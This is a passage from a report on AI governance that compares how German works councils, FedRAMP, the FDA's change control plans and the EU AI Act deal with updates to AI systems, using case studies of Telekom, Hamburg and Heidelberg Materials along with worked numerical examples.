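| Politico, United States | Both tools withdrawn | 15 months to the award, then months of talks | At least 11 |
| Infopro Digital, France | Tools off until consultation ends | At most 6½ months to the order | At most 4 |
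| ChatGPT, Hamburg | Interim order refused | At most 16 days to the decision | None |

Full proceedings take too long to be much use against a single update. By the time the Federal Labour Court ruled on Microsoft 365, Microsoft had renamed the package and two of its components. Such rulings settle a question for later disputes, but they do little for the employees who complained about the original change.

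Interim proceedings can be fast enough, as the Hamburg case shows, though the works council lost there. A judge who has to decide within days has no time to investigate whether an update "fundamentally" changes a system, but can see at once whether the employer sent a notice, obtained a signature or finished a consultation. The successful claims in France and at Politico included duties of this kind, and all of them concerned products that everyone could identify. A claim about a model replaced under an unchanged name is harder to bring, unless the agreement defines the change by a fact that is equally easy to check. The clause on changed results does this by setting a limit of five percentage points. If the insurer's own test finds a change of 12 points and there is no signed approval, the works council can prove the breach with two documents.

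Most disputes about updates should never reach a court, because the parties can create a faster procedure. Section 76 of the Works Constitution Act allows a standing conciliation committee, and IBM's works council and management chose their committee's chairperson in advance, which avoids an argument, or even a court case, about who should chair it. At the insurer, a written objection could suspend the daily quota from the next working day. The IT department and the works council would then have ten working days to agree, and the committee another ten to decide. The clerks would have an answer after four weeks, two weeks before the next update in a six-week cycle.

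## How regulators handle planned and announced changes

Like works councils, some public bodies approve systems that suppliers then change. US government agencies face this problem with cloud services, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with medical devices that contain AI, and the EU with AI systems that could harm people's health, safety or rights. Unlike works councils, these public bodies can make demands of the supplier directly.

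### How US agencies used to approve changes

FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud services for its agencies. A provider with an authorised service used to need permission for significant changes as well, meaning those likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a description of the old procedure, it went roughly like this:

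1. The provider analysed how the change would affect security and discussed it with the authorising official, who accepts the risk on an agency's behalf.
2. Unless the two agreed that the change was routine, the provider wrote a formal request and hired an independent assessor.
3. The assessor drew up a test plan, and the official approved the request and the plan.
4. The provider made the change and the assessor tested it.
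5. The official accepted the result, or the provider had to fix the problems or go back to the previous version.

The official could therefore block a change in advance or have it reversed afterwards. Few works councils have that much control over a supplier's update.

This control caused long delays. FedRAMP (2025) quotes a 2023 statement by the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that wanted a faster procedure, that a change request often took 4 to 12 months. This figure is a rough range rather than a measured average. But FedRAMP also reports that a few overburdened agency security teams held up new features for the whole government. If a supplier released a new version every six weeks, a 12-month wait would put its government customers eight versions behind.

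The need for permission also gave providers a reason to run separate versions of their services for the government. FedRAMP describes these as less effective and more expensive than the commercial versions, and nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 financial years was a government version. A works council that insisted on approving every update could cause a similar problem, because the clerks' approved assistant would fall further behind the commercial version each month.

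### From permission to notice

In 2024 the White House budget office told FedRAMP to let providers make individual changes without advance approval. In April 2025 FedRAMP published draft rules, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*. Its two main arguments were that an agency that authorises a cloud service already expects the provider to keep improving it, and that no single agency should block improvements that other agencies may use. The German Federal Labour Court reasoned similarly about Microsoft 365 when it refused to let one site's works council decide on a cloud that all the sites shared.

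Providers have been able to switch to the new procedure since February 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the aim was for most providers with older authorisations to do so by the end of the year. For them it becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until June. The rules now in force, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), distinguish four types of change:

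| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI function that trains on government data | Announce initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and final plans at least 10 ahead, then report after finishing and again after testing |
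| Class change | Moving the service to a different security class | Get a new assessment |

Thirty business days are six weeks, as long as Telekom's IT committee used to have for a review. But an agency that objects can no longer refuse the change. It can raise concerns with the provider or reconsider whether to use the service, which is a drastic step if thousands of officials depend on it.

The final rules are weaker than the draft. Under the draft, a provider needed an independent assessor's agreement to make a transformative change. It also had to describe how it would reverse the change and, where possible, was supposed to leave agencies out by default. The final rules only recommend an outside review, and only where a person has to judge the security. They drop the duty to describe a rollback and the default of leaving agencies out.

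The adaptive change is the most important entry in the table for AI. Adding a model is an adaptive change, and an agency may learn of it up to two weeks after the provider has installed the model. Replacing a model would probably also be adaptive, because FedRAMP puts swaps of comparable components in the same group. Late notice makes sense for a security programme, since the data stay where they were, but it would not help Ms Weber, the insurance clerk whose workload rose by 12% when a new model classed fewer emails as difficult.

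Two of FedRAMP's safeguards would nevertheless work well in a works agreement. First, the provider classifies its own changes but must record its reasoning and show it to FedRAMP on request. Second, FedRAMP can require a provider to seek advance approval again as part of a formal corrective plan. An agreement could likewise let the employer decide which changes are minor, but require consent for every change for six months if it misclassified two in a year. An employer that classifies honestly would lose little by accepting this, and the supplier wouldn't have to cooperate.

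To judge whether FedRAMP was right to give up prior approval, one would need to know how many harmful changes the old reviews stopped and how many now get through. Shorter waiting times are not enough evidence, because ending prior approval shortens them automatically.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A medical device manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for AI software, which manufacturers could improve by retraining it on new patients' data. Since a 2022 legal reform, they have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change consistent with such a plan needs no new application, as long as the device remains safe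 and effective.

The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025 with the same three components:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies how often changes will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether all devices get the same change or each hospital gets its own. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
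2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data, and they should generally come from different hospitals.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

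The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it finds problems with the plan that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Similarly, a works council could approve an AI system but refuse to approve any later changes in advance.

### A retraining that stays inside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the monitor's AI model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA's example uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are invented.

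Suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and gives ten false alarms per 100 hours. The plan requires significantly fewer false alarms and allows the detection rate to fall by at most two percentage points, to 93%. The manufacturer retrains the monitor and tests the new version on 2,000 recorded emergencies. It detects 1,890 of them, or 94.5%, and false alarms fall to six per 100 hours.

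The manufacturer also has to account for chance:

> 94.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 ÷ 2,000) = 94.5% ± 1.0 percentage points

The true detection rate is therefore probably at least 93.5%, which is above the limit. The manufacturer updates the instructions, informs the hospitals and records the change in its files. It doesn't need to apply to the FDA again.

If the manufacturer had tested only 200 emergencies and detected 189, the rate would still be 94.5%, but the margin would grow to 3.2 points. The true rate could then be as low as 91.3%, so the update would fail.

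In this example the manufacturer must also compare each new version with the original device, which guards against a gradual decline.

### A retraining that leaves its plan

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained monitor performs as well as before, and the manufacturer notices that it can also predict emergencies. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but first needs a new authorisation, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

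A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could look for a more favourable test whenever a new version failed the agreed one.

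The FDA also describes a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions. If the manufacturer wants to offer it directly to patients, it must first get a new authorisation, because patients may misunderstand results that a doctor would question. The recruiter who used the insurer's email assistant to rank applicants also put a product to a new use, but could start without authorisation. A plan that binds the manufacturer can't be used to find out about such changes by customers.

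Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original. The manufacturer made sure that no patient's data appeared in both training and testing. It also compared the new version with the previous one within separate groups of patients, for the same reason that the insurer's Turkish emails are counted separately.

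### Why so few devices have a plan

In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024, so some manufacturers had applied before they knew exactly what it wanted, but that can explain only part of the low figure. Dabek's team found that the procedure was generally accessible even to less experienced manufacturers and concluded that unidentified barriers remained.

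One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know years ahead what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a plan for similar rules in the EU, points out that developers of innovative AI often can't predict this. It adds that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment lead many manufacturers to sell devices whose model never changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026 and that manufacturers generally lock the models after authorisation.

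Locking a model makes approval easier, but the model can become less accurate as hospitals get new equipment or different patients. By contrast, the supplier of an AI office assistant replaces its model every year or so, whether or not the customer wants the change.

Dabek's team also found that 90% of the 43 plans reported a list of changes, but only 72% reported an impact assessment, and 72% reported all the elements the team looked for. The team used FDA databases, so some plans may contain elements that their published summaries omit. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on new labelling or instructions and 30% on direct messages. A nurse who has used a monitor for two years is unlikely to reread the manual, so even a carefully tested change may surprise users.

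### A change plan for the insurer

An employer could write a similar plan for changes that it makes itself. Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune its email assistant every three months so that the drafts reflect new policy terms. It agrees the following plan with the works council:

- The insurer trains the assistant on recent replies from all clerks, after removing names and response times.
- It tests each new version on emails that the works council has held back. The error rate may not exceed that of the first approved version by more than one percentage point, and the assistant must still refuse to rank clerks.
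- The main risk is that better drafts become a reason to demand faster work, so the daily quota stays the same unless the two sides agree to change it.

The works council approves the plan once, and the insurer can then make four updates a year without further negotiations. Training the assistant only on the fastest clerks' replies would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

Such a plan is much less useful when the supplier replaces the model. The insurer can't describe a model that the supplier hasn't finished, and even the supplier may not know all its abilities. They can still agree on the test beforehand, but they can't assess the risks until they have examined the new model.

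### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows planned changes. Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system, such as software for selecting applicants, it must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires the provider to repeat this assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

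Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A provider might therefore write that it will "improve performance through regular retraining", which could cover almost any change.

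The FDA would probably not accept a sentence this vague, but in the EU it might not get an outside check in advance, because providers of most employment systems carry out the assessment themselves. A supervisory authority can demand the documentation later, but by then the plan may have covered several years of changes.

The Act requires the instructions that employers receive with a high-risk system to list the changes that the provider determined in advance. A works council can ask to see this list when the employer registers the system, and the parties can decide which planned changes they want to review themselves.

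These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a supplier of older recruitment software, for example, may prefer to describe its next update as minor.

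### The one-third threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside office assistants. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must, among other things, document their models and have a copyright policy. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this depends mainly on whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

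The insurer will never get near this threshold. A common estimate of the computing power for training is:

> computing operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of words that it processes. Fine-tuning an existing model leaves the number of parameters the same, so the insurer only has to compare tokens. Suppose the supplier trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold is a third of that, or 5 trillion. The insurer trains on 5,000 emails of 400 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 6 million tokens. To reach the threshold, it would need about 830,000 times as much text, which would take almost 2,300 years to collect at 5,000 emails a day.

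If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training used, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²³ operations. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the insurer's training would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the replacement threshold is still about 13,000 times that amount.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of change

But a training run of this size can change how a model behaves, as the experiments with insecure code and medical advice showed. Other changes use no training and so add no operations to the total. For example, an administrator can alter the results considerably by connecting the assistant to a log of clerks' work or by switching off its reasoning.

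A large amount of training can also have little effect on a particular workplace. If a supplier uses half the computing power of the original training to teach a model Japanese and chemistry, an insurer in Cologne may hardly notice.

Computing power measures how much effort went into a change, but the change's effect depends on what the model learned and what people use it for. Two training runs of the same length can therefore have quite different results. Training on 6 million tokens of policy terms may only correct a few details in the drafts, while training on the same number of tokens from the fastest clerks' emails may teach the assistant to skip questions.

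The Commission's choice of a computing-power threshold is understandable, because a company can calculate the figure before it starts modifying a model, and nobody has to agree on a behavioural test that suits every model. The threshold also serves only to determine who has to document a modified model. Copying it into a works agreement as the definition of a material change would be a mistake, because hardly any fine-tuning would then need fresh approval.

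### What regulators have that works councils lack

The table compares the powers behind the three regimes with those behind a German works agreement.

| | FedRAMP | FDA | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Works agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the developer | The provider must explain each notified change | The manufacturer must submit its plan | Authorities can demand documents | Only through the employer's supply contract |
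| Test evidence | Security tests | Tests with limits set in advance | The provider's own assessment | Whatever the employer can obtain or produce |
| Sanctions | Prior approval for future changes | Seizure or a court order | Fines | Court orders against the employer, none against the supplier |
| Approval by the people affected | No | No | No | Yes, through the works council |

Access to the developer makes the biggest difference. A provider under FedRAMP must explain why it is making a change, how the change affects customers and who approved it, while OpenAI and Microsoft don't have to tell a German works council any of this.

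Regulators can also require evidence that a works council couldn't produce itself, such as recordings of thousands of medical emergencies from several hospitals, which even a large insurer can't collect. But someone has to demand good evidence, and the AI Act leaves much of this to the provider. A works council that runs a well-designed test of an office assistant on the company's own emails may know more about a new model's effects than any authority.

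The sanctions differ most in who they apply to. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA generally regards the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and can have it seized. Under the AI Act, a provider that neglects its duties for a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. A works council can take only the employer to court, even when the supplier caused the problem. This may still help, because an employer that can't use an update has a reason to complain to its supplier, but a supplier with millions of customers can ignore a complaint from one of them.

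### What works councils know and can decide

None of the three regimes would have protected Ms Weber. Her assistant isn't a medical device, and the new model didn't endanger the security of any data. The assistant probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act either, since it assigns emails by difficulty, not by the clerks' behaviour or personal traits. Regulators have to limit themselves to certain products and dangers, while a works council can look at anything that changes its colleagues' work.

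A works council also learns things that regulators don't. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because manufacturers don't have to report one. The people who use a system every day may notice that it has become slower or makes different mistakes.

An approved update can lead to changes that the regulator doesn't control. Suppose the retrained intensive-care monitor meets every condition in its plan and is as safe as the FDA required. Because there are fewer false alarms to check, a hospital decides that two nurses can look after a ward at night instead of three, which gives each nurse 50% more patients. The FDA doesn't decide how many nurses a hospital employs. A German works council can't dictate the number either, but the hospital needs its approval for the duty roster, and the council can demand measures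 to protect the nurses' health.

The people affected have some influence on the regulators' general rules. The FDA asked a committee of patients for advice on AI devices in 2020, and FedRAMP invited anyone to comment on its draft. Neither lets patients or officials vote on a particular update. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer must inform employees and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but doesn't need their agreement. The Platform Work Directive also requires consultation.

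A works council can refuse consent, or give it on conditions about the workplace rather than the product. In Ms Weber's case, it could accept the new model on condition that the quota stays at 50 emails a day. A regulator that found nothing wrong with the model would have no reason to impose that condition.

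## How well the agreements have worked in practice

A works council can attach conditions to an update only if it hears of the update in time and has people who can assess it. Most of the evidence on whether councils manage this comes from case studies of large German organisations, and most of the interviewees in those studies represent employees.

### Four organisations, described by employee representatives

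Bargmann's study for the Hans Böckler Foundation, published in July 2023, is the most detailed on agreements for continually changing software. It covers Deutsche Telekom, the city of Hamburg, Schaeffler and Procter & Gamble. Bargmann interviewed works councillors, their staff advisers and union officials, and analysed the agreements and internal publications.

In all four organisations, IT projects had been arriving faster than the employees' side could negotiate about them. In the 1990s and 2000s, an agreement on business software from the supplier SAP could fill binders with screenshots, data fields and permitted reports. Bargmann considers such lists hopeless for a system with several thousand standard reports, and says they seldom changed how employers used the software. The four organisations now settle recurring matters once and use the time saved to follow projects from planning to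 launch.

Process-based agreements reduced the work on each system, but the total workload still grew because the number of systems kept rising. Suppose a works council needs five hours per system instead of ten, while the number of systems rises from 100 to 250 a year. Its workload grows from 1,000 to 1,250 hours a year. The councillors will feel that the agreement has failed, although they would have needed 2,500 hours without it.

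The study has serious limits. The foundation publishes these portraits to give other works councils ideas, so a company whose procedure had collapsed was unlikely to be included. Bargmann advises works councils for a living and lists no managers among the interviewees. The study does not compare these organisations with similar ones that kept negotiating system by system. At least three of the frameworks date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

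Some findings are still credible because they are awkward for the people who reported them. Telekom's works council admitted that it had underestimated how much training its own members needed. Bargmann also writes that decision-making among local, central and group works councils is cumbersome and slow, a complaint that would be less surprising from an employer.

### Hamburg's ready-made clauses

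Hamburg employs about 70,000 people in its offices, schools, police and other services. When several authorities use the same software, state law gives the unions' umbrella organisations, rather than the individual staff councils, the right to negotiate. Since January 2019 the negotiators have had a set of ready-made clauses under ten headings, including data protection, ergonomics, training and changes to systems. They copy the clauses into each new agreement and use its annexes for special rules, such as who may see which data.

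The talks on these clauses took several years, although hardly anyone objected to their content. Rainer Callsen, an adviser to the staff councils of Hamburg's district offices, says the city would rather have negotiated from scratch each time. Its officials used to take weak wording from agreements on fairly harmless systems and propose it for sensitive ones. The ready-made clauses stopped this. Unlike Telekom's framework, however, they don't approve anything in advance, so every system still needs its own agreement. When Bargmann studied the city, 30 systems were waiting for negotiations.

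Hamburg also reviews systems after introducing them. After an agreed period, employees answer an anonymous online survey about their work processes, the software's usability, their equipment and their training. The unions help write the questions and discuss the answers with the city. Bargmann reports that such reviews have led to improvements, for example to a troublesome system in the social welfare office. They also showed that some purchased software was not properly accessible to disabled employees, even where the city had made accessibility a condition of the tender. The city's IT provider then set up a specialist centre for accessibility and ergonomics, and external testing became standard before a purchase.

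This is the study's best evidence that a procedure changed something, because readers can trace each step from the discovery to its consequence. But the procedure doesn't fully explain the change. Callsen says managers act most readily when their own staff complain to them. The clauses also don't specify what must happen when a review finds a fault, so the outcome depends on who is in charge.

A single review is not enough for an AI system that changes after approval. If the insurance company surveys its clerks six months after introducing the email assistant, and the supplier replaces the model in the ninth month, the answers describe a model no longer in use. The insurer would have to repeat the survey, with the same questions, after each material change. Hamburg's clauses on changes were written when software ran on the customer's own servers, and Bargmann expects the city to need new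 ones for cloud software.

### Bots and AI at Heidelberg Materials

When Heidelberg Materials began to use AI, it applied its existing IT procedure instead of writing a new agreement. *Etablierte Strukturen nutzen, um Bots und KI zu regeln* (Grasy and Seibold, 2023) describes two kinds of automation that go through this procedure. Bots are programs that carry out fixed routines, such as merging tables and handling incoming invoices. AI systems help to run the cement kilns and limestone mills. The employer submits a system profile for each, and the works council asks at its regular meetings with management how much time the automation will save and whether it endangers jobs.

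So far the works council is satisfied with the bots, which have relieved employees of dull tasks without anyone losing their job. In the long run, however, it expects AI to replace some jobs completely and doubts that the company can retrain everyone affected, since not every fitter who repairs kilns wants to supervise software all day.

For important or urgent systems, the council consents before the procedure is complete, on condition that the company removes the system if the talks fail. Management wants to avoid having to remove a system, so it listens to requests for changes. Under the Bavarian employers' template, by contrast, a disputed update stays in use and the works council has to act.

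But the procedure has had an easy test. According to Grasy and Seibold, the company's AI systems process no employee data, so the two sides haven't yet had to address transparency or training data. An assistant that reads clerks' emails would raise both issues as soon as it was introduced.

The same company's experience is a good argument for procedures over detailed texts. Its works council had already spent three years renegotiating an agreement on telephones, email and the internet, partly because parliament changed the telecommunications law during the talks. In that time, four complex IT systems could have passed through the existing procedure one after another, even at eight months each.

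### The rarely used veto

*Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed case study, examines how Deutsche Telekom extended its IT procedure to AI. In October 2022 management and the group works council signed an "AI Manifesto". The council sorts AI systems into five levels of risk, and a joint group of experts helps to develop the standards for assessing them. Management must tell the council early how it plans to check a model's quality during operation and what it will do in an emergency. The council can also demand an unscheduled check if there are signs that someone is using a system in breach of the agreement. This right is valuable for unannounced changes, because the council needs only a suspicion to start a check.

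Members of the works council told the researchers that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. Departments may be describing their systems honestly, or the council may not notice when they aren't, since an undiscovered breach never leads to a veto. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of running systems with their profiles.

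The study relies on company agreements and interviews with works council members, so, like Bargmann's, it lacks managers' answers. Peer reviewers can object to weak reasoning but can't fill that gap. Wannöffel also co-wrote the union-side model agreement on AI. Haipeter and colleagues say the new rules are still in a learning phase and call for more research on how they work. They also stress that Telekom is unusual. Nearly 80% of its employees belong to a union, and it develops AI itself.

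In January 2022, Berlin's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society held a three-hour online workshop with 26 works councillors and union officials. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send, 2023), the participants thought process-based agreements suited AI better than rigid rules on technical details, because a system's effects differ between departments and change over time. They also recommended pilot phases, but warned that an employer could use a pilot to bring in AI "through the back door".

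Most of the 26 belonged to the same IG Metall network on AI and automation, so they knew more about the subject than the average works councillor and had probably heard similar advice. They were also describing what they would like, and they said there was little experience of which evaluation methods work.

### How common such agreements are

Nobody keeps a register of German works agreements, so the best representative figures come from a survey of 4,125 works councils in early 2015. *Betriebsvereinbarungen 2015* (Baumann and Maschke, 2016) analyses the survey, which covers workplaces with at least 20 employees. Of these, 94% had at least one works agreement, and the average was 19. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees had about ten, and those with more than 2,000 had about 60.

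The survey had no category for IT or AI. The closest was data protection, on which 63.7% of the workplaces had an agreement. More than a quarter of these agreements, covering roughly 18% of all the workplaces, were about a year old. This suggests that works councils were already working to keep up with technology, but a data protection agreement may contain no procedure for changes. The figures are also more than a decade old, so they can't show how many companies have a procedure for AI today.

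The union project "Arbeit 2020" gives a rougher but more relevant figure. Unions sent consultants and officials into companies to help works councils deal with digital technology, holding up to ten workshops in each. According to Haipeter and colleagues, nearly 100 companies took part and about 20 agreements resulted, most of them on the works council's right to take part in digital projects. So even with free outside help, only about one works council in five obtained an agreement. Some of the others may not have wanted one, but the figure is a reason for caution about expecting small firms to copy Telekom.

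### Why a better result may have another cause

Baumann and Maschke point out that the existence of an agreement doesn't show whether anyone carries it out. Even if companies with agreements treat their employees better, the agreements may not be the reason.

Suppose researchers visit 100 companies with a procedure for AI and 100 without. In the first group, 60% of the companies tell employees about important changes in advance, and in the second only 30%. It looks as if the procedure doubles the share. But suppose the researchers also ask how well management and the works council get on:

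| | Companies with a procedure | Companies without one | Share that give advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good relations | 80 | 20 | 70% in both groups |
| Bad relations | 20 | 80 | 20% in both groups |

Suppose, as an invented example, that companies with good relations tell people about changes 70% of the time and other companies do so 20% of the time, whether or not they have signed an agreement. If 80% of the companies with an agreement have good relations, compared with 20% of those without one, the first group's overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and the second group's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. The agreement has no effect in this example. The rates differ because companies with good relations are more likely both to sign an agreement and to tell people about changes.

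The procedures at Telekom and Heidelberg Materials may not be the only reason for their results, since both companies also have experienced works councils and a long history of cooperation. Approvals at Heidelberg Materials became faster, but nobody has compared them with approvals at a similar company over the same years.

A company with many sites could produce better evidence by introducing a new procedure at a randomly chosen half of them, and at the rest a year later. It would count how many changes the works council at each site learned of before they took effect. Telekom evaluated its pilot before adopting the procedure across the group, but Bargmann gives no figures from that evaluation.

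There is firmer evidence that works councils can limit monitoring. Haipeter and colleagues cite research on wearable devices and digital assistance systems in logistics and manufacturing, where works councils used their co-determination rights to restrict performance monitoring and in return accepted that the technology would save labour. This fits the law, which gives works councils an enforceable say over monitoring but not over how many people a company employs. An agreement on AI is therefore more likely to stop an insurer from ranking its clerks than from employing fewer of them.

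### Time, skill and outside experts

Review takes a lot of time even where it goes well. At Heidelberg Materials, a large IT system can require up to five meetings a month. Over an approval period of six to eight months, that would be as many as 30 to 40 meetings, plus preparation. German law entitles works councils to a full-time member only in workplaces with at least 200 employees, so councillors in smaller ones have to fit the meetings around their regular jobs.

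Studies summarised by Haipeter and colleagues find that most works councils react to digital projects and seldom help to shape them. In smaller firms, they lack time, staff and knowledge. In larger firms, some councils limit themselves to protecting jobs and restricting monitoring because they think this serves employees well enough. A procedure that calls for the council to comment on every draft would not suit these councils.

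Participants in the workshop that Köhne and colleagues describe could not agree on how much technical knowledge councillors need. Some feared that if the IT committee alone dealt with AI, nobody would consider its other effects. Ms Weber's case supports their concern. A computer scientist can measure how differently the new model sorts emails, but only someone who knows the clerks' work can see that the difference will mean six more emails a day.

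Since 2021, section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act has given works councils the right to an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. The right covers the use of AI as well as its introduction, so a council can argue that it also needs an expert when the supplier changes a system the company already has. But agreeing on the person and the fee can take longer than a supplier's notice period, so the two sides should choose an expert and a daily rate in advance.

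A right to an expert is also of little use if the council can't find one. The workshop participants reported trouble finding suitable experts and training. In Hamburg, the unions' outside advisers are not always available as much as the unions would like, and the city has begun to question whether the advisers are necessary.

Heidelberg Materials has not needed outside experts so far. The members of its works council have worked in many parts of the business, and they question the company's own specialists, whom the employer must make available under section 80(2). This is cheap and fast, but an employee who helped choose a system may be reluctant to criticise it in front of the boss.

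A rough calculation shows why small firms have the greatest difficulty. Suppose an expert charges €1,500 a day and the insurer has ten AI systems that each change five times a year. Paying the expert for one day per change would cost €75,000 a year. If the expert instead spends ten days setting up tests that the company's own staff can run, and then two days on each of the five changes that prove material, the bill is €30,000. But the ten days of preparation cost €15,000 whatever the company's size, which is less than €2 per employee in a company of 8,000 and almost €190 in a company of 80. Small firms would do better to share this cost, like that of collecting test cases.

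### Delay and late information

Employers complain that works councils delay software rollouts, while works councils say employers give them too little information and give it too late. There is some evidence for both complaints.

Employers can point to Heidelberg Materials, where complex systems used to take at least a year to approve. Florian Haggenmiller of the service union ver.di, who advised Telekom's works council, accepts that the employer has an interest in avoiding delays. Much of the other evidence is warnings from law firms and employers' associations. These warnings may be justified, but they don't measure how long reviews take or how much of that time is due to the works council.

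Other sources support the works councils' complaint, though most come from the employees' side. In an IG Metall survey that Haipeter and colleagues cite, only a minority of works councils learned of projects early and took part in them. Participants in the 2022 workshop found it hard to get information about planned AI systems and often did not know why the employer wanted them. Some used data protection or workplace safety rules to obtain documents they could not get otherwise. Participants also said that the people responsible for an AI project often work abroad, for instance in the United States, and know little about German co-determination. Some of the delays in informing works councils may therefore result from ignorance of the rules rather than tactics.

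The two sides often give different accounts of the same period. Suppose the insurer plans to launch a system in week 20. It tells the works council in week 4 but doesn't deliver the last document until week 16. The council then reviews the system for six weeks and consents in week 22. The IT department will remember an 18-week procedure that delayed the launch by two weeks, while the works council will remember getting the full documents only four weeks before the planned launch. If the insurer had completed the documents by week 14, the six-week review would have ended on time.

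The parties could settle much of this argument by recording four dates for each system and each material change: when the employer first told the council, when the documents were complete, when the council decided and when the system went live. Telekom's shared software already tracks the steps and deadlines. Heidelberg Materials is developing a similar system that will keep a full history of each application, including questions and answers. If companies published such records without naming products, researchers could compare waiting times with reviewing times. The records would also show where works councils take months to decide after the documents are complete.

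### Workplaces without a works council

All these cases come from a minority of workplaces. In 2014, only 9% of German workplaces with at least five employees had a works council, according to figures that Baumann and Maschke quote. But 41% of employees worked in a workplace with a council, because large companies usually have one. Among workplaces with five to 50 employees, the share with a council was only 5% in western Germany and 6% in the east. A collective agreement between a union and an employer can partly make up for the lack of a council, but 34% of western and 49% of eastern employees had neither.

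Without a works council, there can be no works agreement. The employer alone decides which AI systems to use and when to accept an update, within the law and the employment contracts. An employer might adopt its own review policy to avoid expensive mistakes, but if it later drops a step, no conciliation committee can overrule it.

Individual rights are a poor substitute for a works council agreement. If Ms Weber worked for an insurer without a works council, she could use data protection law to ask which personal data the email assistant stores about her. She wouldn't learn from the answer that the new model counts fewer emails as difficult, because that is a fact about the model, not about her. She would have to notice that her colleagues were also answering more emails than before, and then persuade a manager to look into it.

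She and her colleagues could also elect a works council, which the law allows in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Section 87 covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so the new council could demand negotiations about the assistant even though it was already running. The council would start without training or an agreed procedure, and probably without a record of which model the company first installed.
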